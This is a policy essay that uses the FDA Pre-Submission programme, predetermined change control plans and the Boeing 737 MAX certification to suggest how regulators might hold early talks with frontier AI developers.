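The FDA runs its early talks through the Q-Submission programme. The main type of request is a Pre-Submission, in which a company sends written questions about a product before applying to sell it. Pre-Submissions are voluntary and currently free. FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) sets out the timetable:

| When | What happens |
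|---|---|
| Day 0 | The company sends its questions, with a description of the product, its intended use and any earlier dealings with the FDA |
| By day 15 | The FDA accepts the request or explains what is missing; the clock restarts when the company supplies it |
| By day 30 | The two sides agree a date if the company wants a meeting; if they can't, a manager steps in by day 40 |
| By day 70 | The FDA answers in writing, at least five days before any meeting |
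| Usually days 70–75 | They meet, normally for an hour |
| Within 15 days of the meeting | The company sends draft minutes |
| Within 30 days of the draft | The FDA accepts or edits them; edits become final after another 15 days unless the company objects |

The result of talks before submission depends heavily on the questions a company asks. The FDA recommends no more than 7 to 10 questions, on at most four substantial topics. It will comment on a company's plan, but it won't design a study, check the data in advance or predict whether the product will pass.

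If the FDA reviewed Tern, the imaginary hacking model, the developer could usefully ask, "We plan to give 40 people with no hacking experience two days each to break into a copy of a company network with Tern's help. We will treat one success as a failure of the safeguards. Is this test adequate?" The FDA's list of good questions includes whether a study's acceptance criteria are adequate, so a company can find out what would count as failure before it knows whether it will fail. The developer would not get a useful answer to "Will Tern pass?" or "How should we test Tern?" A company that wants a formal ruling on its product's legal category has to use a separate procedure.

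At the meeting, FDA staff discuss their written answers but generally don't comment on new material. Nobody is allowed to record the conversation. If the two sides disagree about the minutes, they hold a call, and the final minutes note any disagreement that remains. Minutes like these might have settled the dispute over what officials told Anthropic before the launch of Fable 5.

The FDA's advice isn't legally binding, but the agency intends to stand by it if the eventual application matches what the company described and no important new safety issue has emerged. Staff can change the advice if, for example, new research reveals a risk, but they must document the reason and get a manager's agreement. A company that hasn't started its study within a year should check that the advice still applies. Advice on frontier AI would probably need to expire sooner.

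The company doesn't have to follow the FDA's advice, though it should explain why it chose another approach. The FDA may still want evidence later on subjects the company didn't ask about.

### Agreeing on future updates

A company normally needs new permission from the FDA before significantly changing a device. That is awkward for AI software, which companies may want to retrain often. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make any change that fits the plan without a new application.

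In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks companies to describe the changes they plan to make, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as each new version finds at least 90 per cent of the pneumonia cases in a test set and raises false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of the X-rays from healthy patients. If a version misses either target, the company keeps the old one. If the company wants the software to find tumours as well, it has to apply again.

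FDA strongly recommends that companies discuss a plan for future changes to a device in a Pre-Submission first. It can require the company to notify people if the device stops working as intended under the plan. These plans take skill to review because staff have to judge changes that don't exist yet, and FDA officials listed them among the things making digital reviews more complex.

A plan also needs a rule about repeated attempts. A retrained version that is slightly too weak might still have a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. A company that tried ten such versions, each on its own test set, would have a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The plan could limit the number of attempts or require the company to report all of them.

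For general AI models, this approach would probably work best for safeguards. A developer could agree in advance that it may install a new classifier if the classifier blocks a set share of held-back attacks and doesn't stop too many harmless requests. Anthropic had to spend more than two weeks negotiating a change like this in June. Retraining the model is riskier because it can produce unplanned abilities. The plan could require a new review whenever an update raised the model's score on, say, hacking tasks by more than a set amount.

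### Do the talks shorten reviews?

The FDA answers most companies on time. Its *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* counts 4,198 Pre-Submissions in the year to September 2025. The agency had met its deadline for 97 per cent of those that were due. The year before, it met its deadline for 99 per cent of 4,087. For comparison, FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* counts 4,151 applications in 2025 through the most common route to market, the 510(k), in which a company argues that its device is equivalent to one already on sale.

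It is much harder to tell whether the advice speeds up later reviews. The FDA says only that early talks may shorten them. On behalf of AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, Rothstein (2026) argued in *MDUFA VI FDA Public Hearing Statement* that better early communication can avoid extended review cycles, but gave no figures.

Reviews have become slower while the FDA has been answering nearly all its Pre-Submissions on time. The average 510(k) clearance took about 156 days in the first half of 2026, according to an analysis by the investment bank BTIG reported by MedTech Dive. The average for premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, rose from about 402 days in 2025 to 599. MedTech Dive (2026) noted that only 23 devices were approved that way and that a few outliers pushed up the average. The FDA had also lost many staff, so these figures don't show that the talks are useless.

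The FDA's performance against its own targets looks much better than the 599-day average suggests. It aims to decide most premarket approvals within 180 days, and it had met that target in 71 of its 73 decisions on applications from the 2025 financial year, according to FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The two sets of figures cover different groups of devices, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the FDA's clock stops while a company answers its questions. Early talks could help most by shortening these pauses, since a company that already knows what evidence to bring should get fewer questions. An AI law with a 30-day deadline would need to specify when the clock stops, or a reviewer could meet the deadline even if the whole review took months.

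Comparing companies that asked for advice before submission with those that didn't wouldn't show whether the talks make reviews predictable. Companies with unusual devices have more reason to ask, and their reviews would probably be slow anyway. Companies with experienced regulatory staff may also ask more often, and their reviews would probably be quick anyway.

The talks take time too. The FDA estimates that a company spends an average of 137 hours preparing a request, and it may wait 70 days for the answer. If the advice cut a review from 156 days to 120, a company that stopped work while it waited would lose 70 days to save 36. A company that kept developing its product would save time overall. Few AI developers would want to wait 70 days for advice about a review that, under Executive Order 14409, is supposed to take no more than 30.

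### What device makers still complain about

Companies complain that the answer they get can depend on which part of the FDA they ask. In talks about the FDA's next five-year funding agreement, the trade group AdvaMed asked for more consistent performance across the agency's review offices, according to minutes of the October meeting (FDA, 2025). Another trade group, MDMA, wanted the agency to sort Pre-Submissions better and resolve more problems in real time. It also cited reports that the device centre had lost 20 per cent of its staff.

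In November, the two sides agreed on three problems with Pre-Submissions, according to the minutes (FDA, 2025). The growing number of requests was straining staff, companies weren't making the best use of the programme, and some answers could perhaps come sooner than day 70. By January they had settled most of the changes but still disagreed about faster feedback and bundling requests (FDA, 2026).

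The draft agreement, FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, would add a 45-day route for short follow-up questions. A company that thought new advice contradicted earlier advice could ask for a supervisor to review the new advice within 60 days of receiving it. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the FDA would also work on at least eight consistency problems over five years. These changes are sensible, but the companies gave no figure for how often advice conflicts, so it will be hard to tell whether the changes work. Congress has until 30 September 2027 to pass the necessary law.

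### What AI developers get

Developers of general AI models already talk to reviewers, but on much looser terms:

| | Is there a written record? | Does the advice bind? | Is it open to every developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA Pre-Submission | Yes, written answers and any meeting minutes | Not in law, but the FDA intends to keep to it unless the facts change | Yes, for any company planning an application |
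| Executive Order 14409 | Some emails and letters, which the government has withheld from the public | No | Unclear; the framework reportedly covers only leading closed models |
| EU AI Office | Article 91 doesn't require minutes of its structured dialogue | No, though the Commission can later make a developer's promises binding | No right to talks; the AI Office chooses whether to hold them |
| UK AI Security Institute | Private discussions and test results | No, and it doesn't decide on releases | No, the institute chooses which models to test |

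In America, the main problem is that the Commerce Department could still impose export controls on a model, whatever another agency had told its developer. Companies can rely on the FDA's promise because the same agency gives the advice and makes the decision. An AI reviewer could copy the FDA's forms, deadlines and minutes, but developers still couldn't predict the outcome if another department could ignore the reviewer's decision.

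The EU could adopt the FDA's approach more easily, since the Commission both holds the informal talks and enforces the law. The Commission could start by sending the developer a short note after each meeting, listing what the developer had described, what evidence the AI Office wanted and what would change the Office's mind.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The main objection to early talks is that they can bring a reviewer too close to the company. Someone who has spent months helping a developer prepare may find it hard to reject the submission. Critics often point to the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA, America's aviation regulator, certified in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

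The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of its certification work, as American law allows. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate. In September 2020 the House transportation committee reported that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had failed to pass on important information. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety questions at Boeing's request. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

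The argument over pilot training is the closest parallel to a Pre-Submission. Boeing wanted the FAA to agree that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX after a computer course, without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In August 2016 the FAA group responsible for training provisionally agreed. The group thought MCAS activated only in rare high-speed conditions, but Boeing had already extended it to low speeds.

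Boeing didn't correct the mistake, and the group's final report in 2017 didn't mention MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. The FAA itself could have caught the mistake. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but the people who decided on training said they hadn't known about it.

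Under the FDA's rule, Boeing could not have relied on the provisional agreement once the plane stopped matching the description. But such a rule works only if the company admits its product has changed or the reviewer checks. An AI safety reviewer could require the developer to sign a list of every important change since the early talks, and then compare the final model with the one discussed in those talks.

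The case is weaker evidence against early talks in general. Much of the failure came from letting Boeing's employees act for the regulator and from Boeing withholding information. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the FAA's system as effective, so the official inquiries didn't all agree about delegation. Part of the FAA's trouble with MCAS was that FAA experts had too little contact with its designers, and banning early talks would have made that worse.

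### Safeguards and their costs

Publishing minutes of talks before submission would let outsiders see whether a reviewer had lowered its standards for a favoured company. The FDA already publishes minutes of its funding talks with industry, including attendees' names. But it keeps the existence of individual Pre-Submissions confidential, subject to freedom-of-information law, because they can reveal a company's plans. AI developers would have the same worry about unreleased models, and both sides might move some discussion from meetings to phone calls. The reviewer could instead publish a list of meetings immediately and edited minutes six months after a model's release. That would protect most secrets, but the minutes would appear too late for the public to influence the decision to release the model.

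Another safeguard is to have different people advise the developer and assess the model. The assessors would then have no advice of their own to defend. At the FDA, members of the review team normally attend Pre-Submission meetings, which makes the advice more useful because the company hears from the people who will examine its application. Separate assessors might disagree with the advisers, which would bring back the inconsistency that device makers complain about. They might also not know what the advisers know, as happened inside the FAA. And the reviewer would need twice as many experts, who are already scarce.

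A version that needs fewer staff would keep one team but require an experienced person who took no part in the talks to approve the final decision. That person would see the full record and would have to give written reasons for departing from the early advice. This might add a few days to each review, or longer if the person had to learn about the model from scratch.

Equal access would stop a few large companies from learning the reviewer's expectations before anyone else. It seems workable, since 51 per cent of the companies that filed 510(k)s in 2025 qualified as small businesses. But it takes a lot of staff time, and the FDA is already looking for ways to manage demand. The draft agreement applies the target for timely answers to only the first 5,000 Pre-Submissions a year. It would also introduce a fee for a company's initial request, which the company could credit against some later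 fees. A small company that never submitted an application would lose the money.

An AI reviewer would deal with far fewer companies. If 30 developers each made four requests a year, and each request took 100 staff hours, the reviewer would need about seven full-time staff. It could save some of that time by publishing any answer that would apply to other developers, with the company's name removed. The largest developers would lose an advantage, because they could no longer ring an official they know and keep the answer to themselves.
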